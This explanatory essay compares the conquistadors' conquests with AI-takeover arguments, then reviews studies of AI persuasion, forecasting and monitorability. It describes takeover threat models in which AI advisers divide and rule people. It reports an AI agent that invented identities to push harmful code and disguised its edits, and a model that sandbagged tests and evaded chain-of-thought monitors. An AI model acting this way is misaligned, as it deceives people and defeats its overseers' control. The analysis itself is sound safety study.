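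The Mexica also learned quickly once the fighting started. They made longer spears to use against horsemen and zigzagged their canoes so that gunners could not aim. When they captured a cannon and found they could not use it, they sank it in the lake. Townsend nevertheless believes that the Spaniards or a later expedition were bound to win because of their steel, horses and ships. In July 1520, more than a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the artist Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec treasures on display in Brussels. The Mexica had no comparable way to learn about Charles V's capital.

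### Clendinnen and Restall

Inga Clendinnen answered Todorov in 1991 by arguing that both sides misread each other. Cortés expected the Mexica to surrender once he had cut off their food and broken their army. They kept refusing, and he destroyed the city he had wanted to give to the king. According to Townsend's summary of Clendinnen's findings, Mexica warriors respected the Spaniards' horses but despised the men. They often did not want Spaniards for sacrifice and killed them with a blow to the back of the head, as they killed criminals.

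During the siege, for example, the Spaniards built a catapult. Cortés wrote that although it failed to work, it caused such terror that he had thought the enemy might surrender. The Nahua account describes the stone falling almost straight down, and the Spaniards quarrelling and jabbing their fingers in one another's faces. The London Review of Books' *The Conquest of Mexico* similarly describes misunderstanding between a legal culture and a ceremonial one, though it adds that they shared many assumptions.

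Restall treats both easy communication and fatal misunderstanding as myths. The conquistadors created the first by reporting long speeches as if nobody had needed to translate them, and modern writers who corrected them created the second by making misunderstanding the cause of defeat. Restall's view lies between the two, and the cases support him. The people of Tabasco understood Grijalva well enough to say that they already had a lord, and Atahualpa knew that the Spaniards had robbed his storehouses, so both could see that the newcomers were dangerous without a better interpreter.

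### Languages, quarrels and intentions

The dispute is easier to settle if each side's knowledge of the other's languages, quarrels and intentions is considered separately. The Spaniards had a clear advantage in languages because, although few of them learned Nahuatl or Quechua, they controlled nearly everyone who could translate. They gained this control mainly through the Caribbean practice of kidnapping people to use as interpreters, although Cortés found his two best interpreters largely by luck.

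The Spaniards also learned more about their opponents' quarrels than their opponents learned about theirs, mostly through informants from rival groups. The Totonacs came to Cortés's camp and told him about the Aztec empire's divisions. Todorov credits Cortés with finding these divisions, but his skill lay in how he used the news. Townsend adds that he won and kept allies partly by burning the towns of those who refused to join him. Pizarro had similar informants, but the war between the Inca brothers was over by the time he reached Cajamarca, and knowing about it helped him more after he captured Atahualpa than before.

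Moctezuma could also exploit a Spanish quarrel when he heard of one. Within weeks of Narváez's landing, the two were in touch. But Moctezuma could not find out about the disputes in Cuba and Spain that had sent Cortés and Narváez to Mexico, or how many more ships might come.

Neither side understood the other's intentions well. Moctezuma seems not to have expected the Spaniards, whom he was feeding, to put him in irons, and Atahualpa's captains told him that the Spaniards were hiding from fear. The Spaniards did no better at Toxcatl, and Cortés thought Tenochtitlan was quiet on the day it rose against him. Their most effective method, which they had learned in the Caribbean and Panama, was to seize the ruler, and this did not require them to know what he was thinking. *Old World Princes And New World Potentates*, a study of how Spaniards saw foreign rulers, says that they looked for the highest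 authority everywhere they went, though they sometimes found it hard to tell who really mattered.

The Spaniards also suffered less from their mistakes. When they wrongly suspected a plot, the victims were usually other people, although after Toxcatl the Spaniards lost between four and six hundred of their men in the flight from the city. Moctezuma's and Atahualpa's misjudgments of the Spaniards led to their capture and death.

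After their victory, the Spaniards understood the people they ruled little better than before. In the 1520s the Franciscans opened a school in Mexico, and Cortés ordered the Nahua nobles to send their sons. Townsend writes that the families sent servants instead, confident that the friars would not notice.

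## The comparison with an AI that understands human society

The Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires were few and at first knew almost nothing about either state. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence therefore treat the conquests as a precedent. They fear that an AI system with its own aims might learn how human society works and gain control of it by setting people against one another.

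### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo makes the case in the most detail in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), written while he worked at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He had heard other researchers argue that one AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. He offered Cortés and Pizarro as counterexamples, along with Afonso de Albuquerque, who had captured key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513.

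Kokotajlo accepts that Spanish weapons mattered but doubts that they were enough. He doubts that five hundred local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, although they would have known the country much better than he did. His "non-expert guess" is that the Spaniards also had strategic and diplomatic cunning. They knew when they could break their word, which outrages people would tolerate and how to win allies, while the people they invaded often misjudged them. He attributes this to experience, since Spaniards and Portuguese had done this sort of thing before.

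Kokotajlo also stresses how little the Spaniards knew when they began. He says Cortés set out after hearing rumours of a wealthy empire, and that both Cortés and Pizarro had to learn on the way who held power and who was quarrelling with whom. If Elliott is right that Cortés heard of Moctezuma only after landing, Cortés knew even less than Kokotajlo supposes.

Kokotajlo infers from this that an AI could be dangerous even if it escaped from its training knowing only a few general facts about its makers, provided it learned quickly. It would need only about as much advantage over its enemies as Cortés had over his, not miraculous weapons or the ability to talk anyone into anything. He pictures a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, rather than between humans and robots. The side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, using the humans who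 obey them to put down the others.

Four months later, in a short talk titled *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described a military takeover as a "diplomatic process" of persuading people to obey. The conqueror defeats his rivals a few at a time and becomes the ruler people accept because they expect everyone else to accept him. Game theorists call such a natural point of agreement a Schelling point. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, sometimes including the defeated rivals, as with the Tlaxcalans.

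Kokotajlo's essay does not mention Malintzin, Aguilar or any other interpreter. This is a serious omission, because much of the cunning he credits to the Spaniards depended on interpreters. When Cortés had the tribute collectors arrested and then secretly freed two of them, he was acting on what Malintzin had told him about the collectors' demands. Kokotajlo also makes the Spaniards' judgment seem more reliable than it was. Alvarado, for example, badly misjudged which outrages the Mexica would tolerate when he attacked the dancers at Toxcatl.

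### His disclaimer and his later reading

Kokotajlo begins the essay by saying that he is not a historian, has not investigated the cases in detail, and is not proving anything about AI with them. In a later post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he adds that he had read only Wikipedia articles. Before starting a 1,400-page volume of William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of both conquests, he wrote down some predictions so that he could not bend what he read to fit his beliefs. He was 80 per cent confident, for example, that the number of Cortés's allies who died of disease was within a factor of ten of the number of his enemies who did.

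The main objection Kokotajlo had faced was about disease. Matthew Barnett and other readers argued that epidemics explained the conquests far better than cunning did, and Kokotajlo added a caveat that small forces might succeed only "in times of chaos & disruption". He later withdrew the caveat, writing that he had read three giant history books and that his original claims were correct.

Smallpox had not reached central Mexico when Cortés seized Moctezuma, so Kokotajlo had some reason to withdraw the caveat, at least for the first part of the war. But reading Prescott would not have corrected his picture of who understood whom, because Prescott relied heavily on the conquerors' own accounts, in which Spaniards and Indians exchange long speeches with little mention of the interpreters.

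### What his readers replied

Kokotajlo's essay left him wondering why no local ruler had used the conquistadors' divisions against them, given that Cortés was defying his governor and Pizarro's men ended up fighting a civil war. On the online forum LessWrong, one reader wondered whether language was a factor, since nobody could easily approach one conquistador behind another's back if nearly everything had to go through Malintzin.

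This fits the first months in Mexico, when a noble who wanted to sound out a discontented Spaniard would have had to go through Malintzin and Aguilar, who both worked for Cortés. It fits less well after Narváez landed, when Moctezuma could reach a Spanish commander without going through Cortés. Relying on one interpreter was also dangerous for the Spaniards. If Malintzin had deserted in the summer of 1519, as Melchorejo had in the spring, Cortés would have gone back to bargaining by signs.

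Another reader thought that small groups of similar people found it easier to stay united. Kokotajlo replied that there had been many chances to set the Spaniards against each other, including times when they were already fighting among themselves. He suggested that the Spaniards had been better at learning about the Aztecs than the Aztecs were at learning about them. He thought this was more likely because the Spaniards had experience as explorers and conquerors than because there were fewer of them to learn about.

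Experience is probably the best explanation, but in the Caribbean the Spaniards had mostly learned a routine of kidnapping interpreters and seizing rulers, which took little understanding of the people they captured. This weakens the inference from conquistadors to AI. Kokotajlo concedes that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, and supposes that greater intelligence might give it the same benefits. The conquests cannot support this idea, because there is no reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Mexica or the Incas.

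One reader asked whether the exploitation had been mutual, since Cortés's allies had found a new way to defeat Tenochtitlan. The allies lost the struggle for power afterwards, but the reader argued that somebody was always going to lose it. People discussing Kokotajlo's talk made a similar point, citing Restall. They said that the indigenous peoples were not united, and that many were already looking for allies against their strongest neighbour. The Spaniards, who did not speak their languages, worked through local lords and took over existing systems of tribute and labour.

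The Cempoalans tried to use Cortés, most obviously when they used a false report to send him against Tzinpantzinco. Kokotajlo, who estimates that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army, can accept this and keep his main argument. The AI he describes would not have to fool its human followers completely. They might follow its advice because it really helped them against a rival, as the Tlaxcalans followed Cortés, and discover only later that they could not get rid of it.

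Other critics doubted that the Spaniards were as successful as he thought. One pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro had brought down new and unpopular empires, and that the Maya, who had many small states, resisted the Spaniards much better. Seizing a ruler works only where many people obey him. Another noted that in Brazil and parts of Africa, local people sometimes played Europeans off against each other.

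Kokotajlo had denied choosing only the successes, arguing that the conquistadors' few victories were not accompanied by many failures. Asked about failures after his talk, he said that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered about the Americas, found little and starved, and that this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. He did not count these as failed conquests, because there was no third great empire for them to attack. But these parties had the same equipment and experience as Cortés and Pizarro, and de la Cuesta thinks that some conquistadors failed for lack of interpreters, which would mean that experience and cunning were not enough on their own.

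### Rival AIs

Cortés hurried partly because another Spaniard might get to Mexico's riches first. *Cortes AI Risk and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay written with the help of GPT-4 and on LessWrong by early January 2024, starts from this rivalry. It imagines several groups of AIs, all growing stronger relative to humans. Each fears that another will be the first to seize valuable and poorly defended resources, such as data centres. One group might therefore go to war with humanity before it was sure of winning. It would then need human collaborators, as Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans, and people might defeat it, as the Aztecs might have defeated Cortés.

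This makes better use of the history than a comparison based on Cortés's genius, because it explains why a weaker party might attack early and depend on local help. The essay's argument about what happens to collaborators is less secure. The essay claims that the Spaniards gave their allies substantial long-term benefits, and infers that an AI might keep its promises to protect its reputation. But Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards betrayed their allies and broke treaties with them. The Tlaxcalans were treated better than other peoples after the war, but they had told Cortés that they had never had a master, and now they were subjects of the king of Spain.

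The essay also credits Cortés with exploiting local myths and prophecies to weaken the Aztecs from within, and warns that AIs might use people's religious and moral beliefs against them. This is the weakest parallel, since the legend of Cortés as a returning god took shape mostly after the conquest, and Kokotajlo knew that historians had largely rejected it. The essay states its other assumptions plainly, including that several AIs compete, that they do not share their makers' aims, and that none suddenly pulls far ahead.

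### Understanding an opponent and understanding a society

An AI might understand people better than people understand the AI. Todorov argued that the Spaniards understood the Mexica better than the Mexica understood them, and the conquests illustrate this imbalance for languages and local quarrels, though not for intentions. Cortés also claimed to speak for a great king while disobeying that king's governor, and Moctezuma could not check the claim. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could bluff similarly by telling people to accept its proposals because every later AI will say the same thing. People without independent knowledge of AI would find that hard to check.

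The conquests of Mexico and Peru offer no example of the stronger claim, that an AI might understand human society better than people themselves do. Cortés did not know more about the Aztec empire than the people who lived in it, and he learned almost everything he knew from them. The University of Texas (2024) credits Malintzin's command of courtly Nahuatl with making the Aztec elite take her more seriously. Cortés relied on her for that skill and never learned it himself.

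Local people could be wrong about their own country. The Cempoalans told Cortés that the Tlaxcalans would welcome him. He had no better information, and he learned of the mistake only when the Tlaxcalans attacked him.

The two claims call for different defences. If an AI merely understands its opponents better than they understand it, people can still correct its mistakes about their own affairs and notice when its account of a neighbour is false. The people of Tzinpantzinco could expose the Cempoalans' lie because they knew their own town. If an AI knew human society better than people do, they might have no such advantage, and asking each other might not help. The conquests provide no evidence that this could happen, so any argument that it could has to rely on evidence about AI systems.

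### An outsider who hears every side

Cortés did have some knowledge that nobody in Mexico had, because he could talk to peoples who were at war with one another and learn things they would not tell each other. When the Mexica and the Tlaxcalans denounced each other to him, for example, he let each side believe he trusted it more.

An AI could be in a similar position if two rival governments, or two companies in a negotiation, used the same system for advice. Each side might tell the system what it was hiding from the other, even without trusting it much, if it found the system useful enough to talk to. This is the closest similarity between the two cases, and it does not require the AI to understand either side better than that side understands itself.

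Cortés had an advantage because he remembered what one group had told him when he spoke to the next, and the groups seldom told each other about their dealings with him. An AI system gains the same advantage only if it, or the company running it, keeps and combines its conversations with different clients. Those clients could also agree to compare the advice they receive, which the Mexica and the Tlaxcalans were unlikely to do in 1519.

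Hearing every side can also mislead, as it probably misled Cortés at Cholula. An AI that collected accusations from rivals would face the same problem. It might have many more sources to compare, but if they had all heard the same rumour, their agreement would prove little.

### Differences between an AI and the conquistadors

The conquistadors came to Mexico and Peru as strangers. AI systems learn from text that people have written, so they start with a great deal of information about human society and need no interpreter. Nobody could mislead an AI as easily as a poor interpreter like Francisco could mislead Alvarado. But doing without an interpreter also removes a safeguard, because nobody like Malintzin could soften a threat or leave something out.

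However, text gives an AI only indirect knowledge of human society. An AI that learned about the meeting of Cortés and Moctezuma only from Cortés's letter would conclude that Moctezuma had given up his empire. It would need other accounts to see why historians doubt this, and for many events no other account exists. People also write little about what they consider obvious, such as when a host who says "this is your house" does not mean it. An AI may therefore lack such knowledge even if it has read far more than Cortés ever heard.

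In *The Silicon Conquistadors*, a book chapter that cites material from 2025, the lawyer and applied ethicist Lobo uses the comparison to argue that humanity as a whole is now at a disadvantage. He says that people with more data are better off than people with less, and describes the ships of AI approaching our shores on the winds of "our own aggregate data". Kokotajlo, by contrast, argues that the Spaniards won despite having very little data. The history supports Kokotajlo, at least for the start of the conquests, so the Spaniards are a poor example of power based on superior data. Lobo's underlying concern, that people may be subdued with knowledge they supplied themselves, has a closer parallel in what the Tlaxcalans told Cortés. Fleischer (2025) focuses on who owns the data, and casts as the conquistadors companies that take people's personal data and intellectual property to train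 AI, comparing this to the plunder of indigenous wealth.

People also build AI systems and can study them. Moctezuma could send painters to draw Cortés, but he couldn't put Cortés in the same situation twice to see whether he behaved the same way. Developers can do this repeatedly with an AI system, and can also examine its internal workings. Lobo doubts how much this helps, and quotes Judd Rosenblatt, the head of an AI company, who said in 2025 that even leading engineers had no idea how AI works. Rosenblatt's remark is too sweeping, but developers can examine a system without understanding it. Studying an opponent up close can also be dangerous. If Restall is right, Moctezuma let the Spaniards into his capital to study them, which gave them the chance to capture him.

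Lobo also warns against "potential Malinches" who might help AI against the rest of humanity. He compares Malintzin with Urban, a Hungarian gun maker who offered his services to the Byzantine emperor, was turned down, and made a great cannon for the Ottomans instead. But Urban could choose whom to work for, while the Tabascans gave Malintzin to the Spaniards as a gift. The Totonac and Tlaxcalan lords fit this warning better, because they had some choice and sided with a powerful stranger to defeat a neighbour.

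Human allies might not matter for long in any case. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans", describing a future in which a few companies each run up to a million copies of their best systems. The Spaniards, by contrast, needed local people throughout both wars to feed them, carry their baggage, fight beside them and guide them, so local people always had something to bargain with.

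Lobo thinks people today can still halt what threatens them, which the conquered peoples could not do. He notes that around 1550 the Spanish king ordered a pause in the conquests while scholars debated at Valladolid whether they were just, and he would like a similar debate about AI. That pause came almost thirty years after Tenochtitlan fell, and the debaters were Spaniards.

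## How well AI systems understand people, and how well people understand them

Researchers have begun to test parts of the claims that an AI might understand people better than they understand it, and that it might understand human society better than people do. They have measured how well AI systems persuade people and predict people's behavior, and how much people can learn from an AI system's written reasoning.

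### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

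The skilled persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners were the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed over three weeks. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

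| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

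Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters spend eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they used more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance. AI still led them by 4.1 points.

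The AI systems lost their lead over the coached debaters only when they had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Before that, the debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI systems' checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more people, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

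These results suggest that the AI systems won by supplying more information. The results are weak evidence that AI understood the participants better than the debaters did. The researchers had instructed every model to persuade by giving information, whoever the listener was. The models could still adapt to what people wrote, so some skill in reading people may have helped, but it gave the models no lead at human speed.

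The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also gave participants a second chance to donate, about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, and found no lasting effect from either. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters where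 they had little to lose, and the experiments do not show that an AI could talk a government out of an alliance.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers had already found that GPT-4 could predict experimental results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had it simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer in 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match, and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

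In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used large language models to predict the outcomes of 276 experiments that economists had run outside the laboratory, and 78 per cent of the predictions were correct. The method did poorly on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known publications, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data.

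Training a model on people's answers also helps it predict them. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, their best model's predictions were 26 per cent closer to the real spread of answers than they were without this training.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), the economist Eva Vivalt took more care to rule out the possibility that models were recalling published results. An AI model wrote forecasting questions using only the plans that economists register before they run a study, and other models answered them without internet access. Vivalt compared the answers with results that first appeared after each model's training data ended. Most of the 14,103 questions did not match a usable number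 in the finished papers, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a unit for how much people differ from one another. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is less than one point. But most of the real effects were also small, so always predicting no effect would have been fairly close too. Astra's squared error, a measure that penalises large misses heavily, was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers.

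The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges contained it 75 to 83 per cent of the time.

Vivalt cannot fully rule out that some results had leaked into the training data. But the models still beat the average of the other papers when she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those they had predicted best. She compared the models with simple statistical rules, not with economists' own forecasts, so the results do not show that the models understood these interventions better than specialists. Longer plans also tended to produce better forecasts, so some of the accuracy may come from the researchers who wrote the plans, since they knew the setting and had chosen something they thought worth trying.

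### Simulating one person

Other researchers try to build a "digital twin", a model that answers questions as one particular person would. *Mind the Gaps*, a 2026 overview, describes a project that built such agents for 1,052 people from two-hour interviews and surveys. It reports that the agents reproduced participants' answers about 85 per cent as consistently as the participants reproduced their own.

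*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calculates the 85 per cent score by dividing the agent's accuracy by the person's accuracy in repeating their own answers two weeks later. Because people change some of their answers, the agents got fewer than 85 per cent of the answers right. If someone gave the same answer 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a score of 85 per cent would have matched 68 per cent of the original answers.

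A larger data set, Twin-2K-500, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to about 500 questions. The twins built from it were 72 per cent accurate, or 88 per cent after the same adjustment. But their answers varied less than those of the real people, which suggests that the twins were partly giving typical answers.

The strongest negative result comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large study in which twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of their human counterparts, which accounts for roughly 4 per cent of the differences between people. The twins were modestly more accurate than the same language model without any personal information.

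High accuracy and low correlation can occur together. If nine people in ten answer yes to a question, a digital twin that always answers yes will be right 90 per cent of the time but won't identify anyone who would answer no. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that describing a person in more detail still fails to make a model faithful to that individual.

### Competing with forecasters

On the forecasting site Metaculus, AI programs and experienced people predict the same public events, such as whether a government will pass a law. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points a question, a difference easily explained by chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every program individually.

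An AI did win a less controlled competition, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies describes such tournaments as closer to exhibitions than strict tests. He also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark in July.

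He thinks the programs' main advantage is that they can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. One read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. As in the persuasion experiments, the ability to handle a lot of information seems to make up for weaker judgment. The best programs forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters, but this falls short of knowing society better than people do.

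### Averages, individuals and factions

A model can predict a group's average answer without understanding any one member, because individual differences largely cancel out. The average answer of 1,000 randomly chosen people varies by chance only about 3 per cent as much as individual answers do. Vivalt's small errors are therefore compatible with low accuracy for individuals. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) similarly warns that a digital twin can pass a test at one level, such as the whole population, and fail at another.

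Persuading one person is a different task again, because the persuader can watch how the listener responds and try another argument, without having to know beforehand which will work. Hackenburg and colleagues measured success as an average over thousands of conversations, so an AI could score well and still fail to persuade many individuals.

Knowledge of which factions would break with whom is harder to test in this way. A break may depend on a few leaders, whose differences do not cancel out, and on grievances and plans they hide. Each leader's choice also depends on what the others seem likely to do. The Totonac lords hated Moctezuma's rule, but they turned pale when his tribute collectors arrived and seized the collectors only after long argument from Cortés. A good survey of Totonac opinion would have recorded this hatred but probably would not have shown what the lords would do under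 that pressure.

None of the studies above tested this ability directly. The nearest evidence concerns conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what would happen if someone did a particular thing, such as whether the lords would stand by Cortés if he had the collectors arrested. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog post, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told the blog's author that the systems had probably improved since, but were still behind the best human forecasters. The institute was preparing a new test.

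### An agent and a software maintainer

In August 2026 AISI disclosed a case in which an AI agent had tried to manipulate someone outside any persuasion experiment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a computer-security exercise with seven models, in which staff gave the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

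In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

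Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It evidently had some idea of what might sway a reviewer, since it tried to make the code look as though it had other people's support. But the maintainer it targeted was better placed to resist than Hackenburg's participants, because a maintainer knows the project, can inspect the code and has reason to distrust strangers who want something approved. The people of Tzinpantzinco had a similar advantage when they exposed the Cempoalans' story about their town. AISI warned, however, that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

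### What people can read of an AI system

Developers can record all the activity inside a model as it works, which nobody can do with a person's brain, but the recorded numbers are hard to interpret. Researchers in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, have matched some patterns of activity to recognisable concepts, and can alter a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. They cannot yet explain everything a large model does in terms a person could check.

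Even with good records, AISI's investigation could not establish with certainty when Mythos 5 understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. Its staff had combined automated scanning of the agents' transcripts with expert analysis.

Investigators rely heavily on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. People or other AI systems can read this text for signs of deception. Gizmodo noted in 2026 that several OpenAI researchers had signed a 2025 paper describing this as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. It is fragile because nothing guarantees that the written reasoning will be complete or honest.

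OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text.

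The admission is credible because OpenAI had no commercial reason to make it, but it is limited because most of the findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide. OpenAI reported that Astra respected safety limits better than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. If those flags came partly from reading Astra's reasoning, some of the improvement could mean only that there was less in the reasoning to find.

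There is no common scale for comparing how well AI systems understand people with how well people understand AI systems. The measurements suggest that the balance may be shifting in the AI systems' favour, since newer models have improved at forecasting while OpenAI's newest became harder to monitor. People still have tools that Moctezuma lacked. OpenAI, for example, learned of this weakness by ordering Astra to hide its intentions and checking whether the monitors caught it.

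Some experts worry more about the models that will follow Astra. Fortune (2026) reported their alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that can run the same layers of a network repeatedly before producing the next piece of text. This allows more of the work to happen without appearing in writing. The experts did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to follow, but they feared that other companies would copy and extend it until people could no longer read their models' reasoning at all. Kokotajlo told Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to help create an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.
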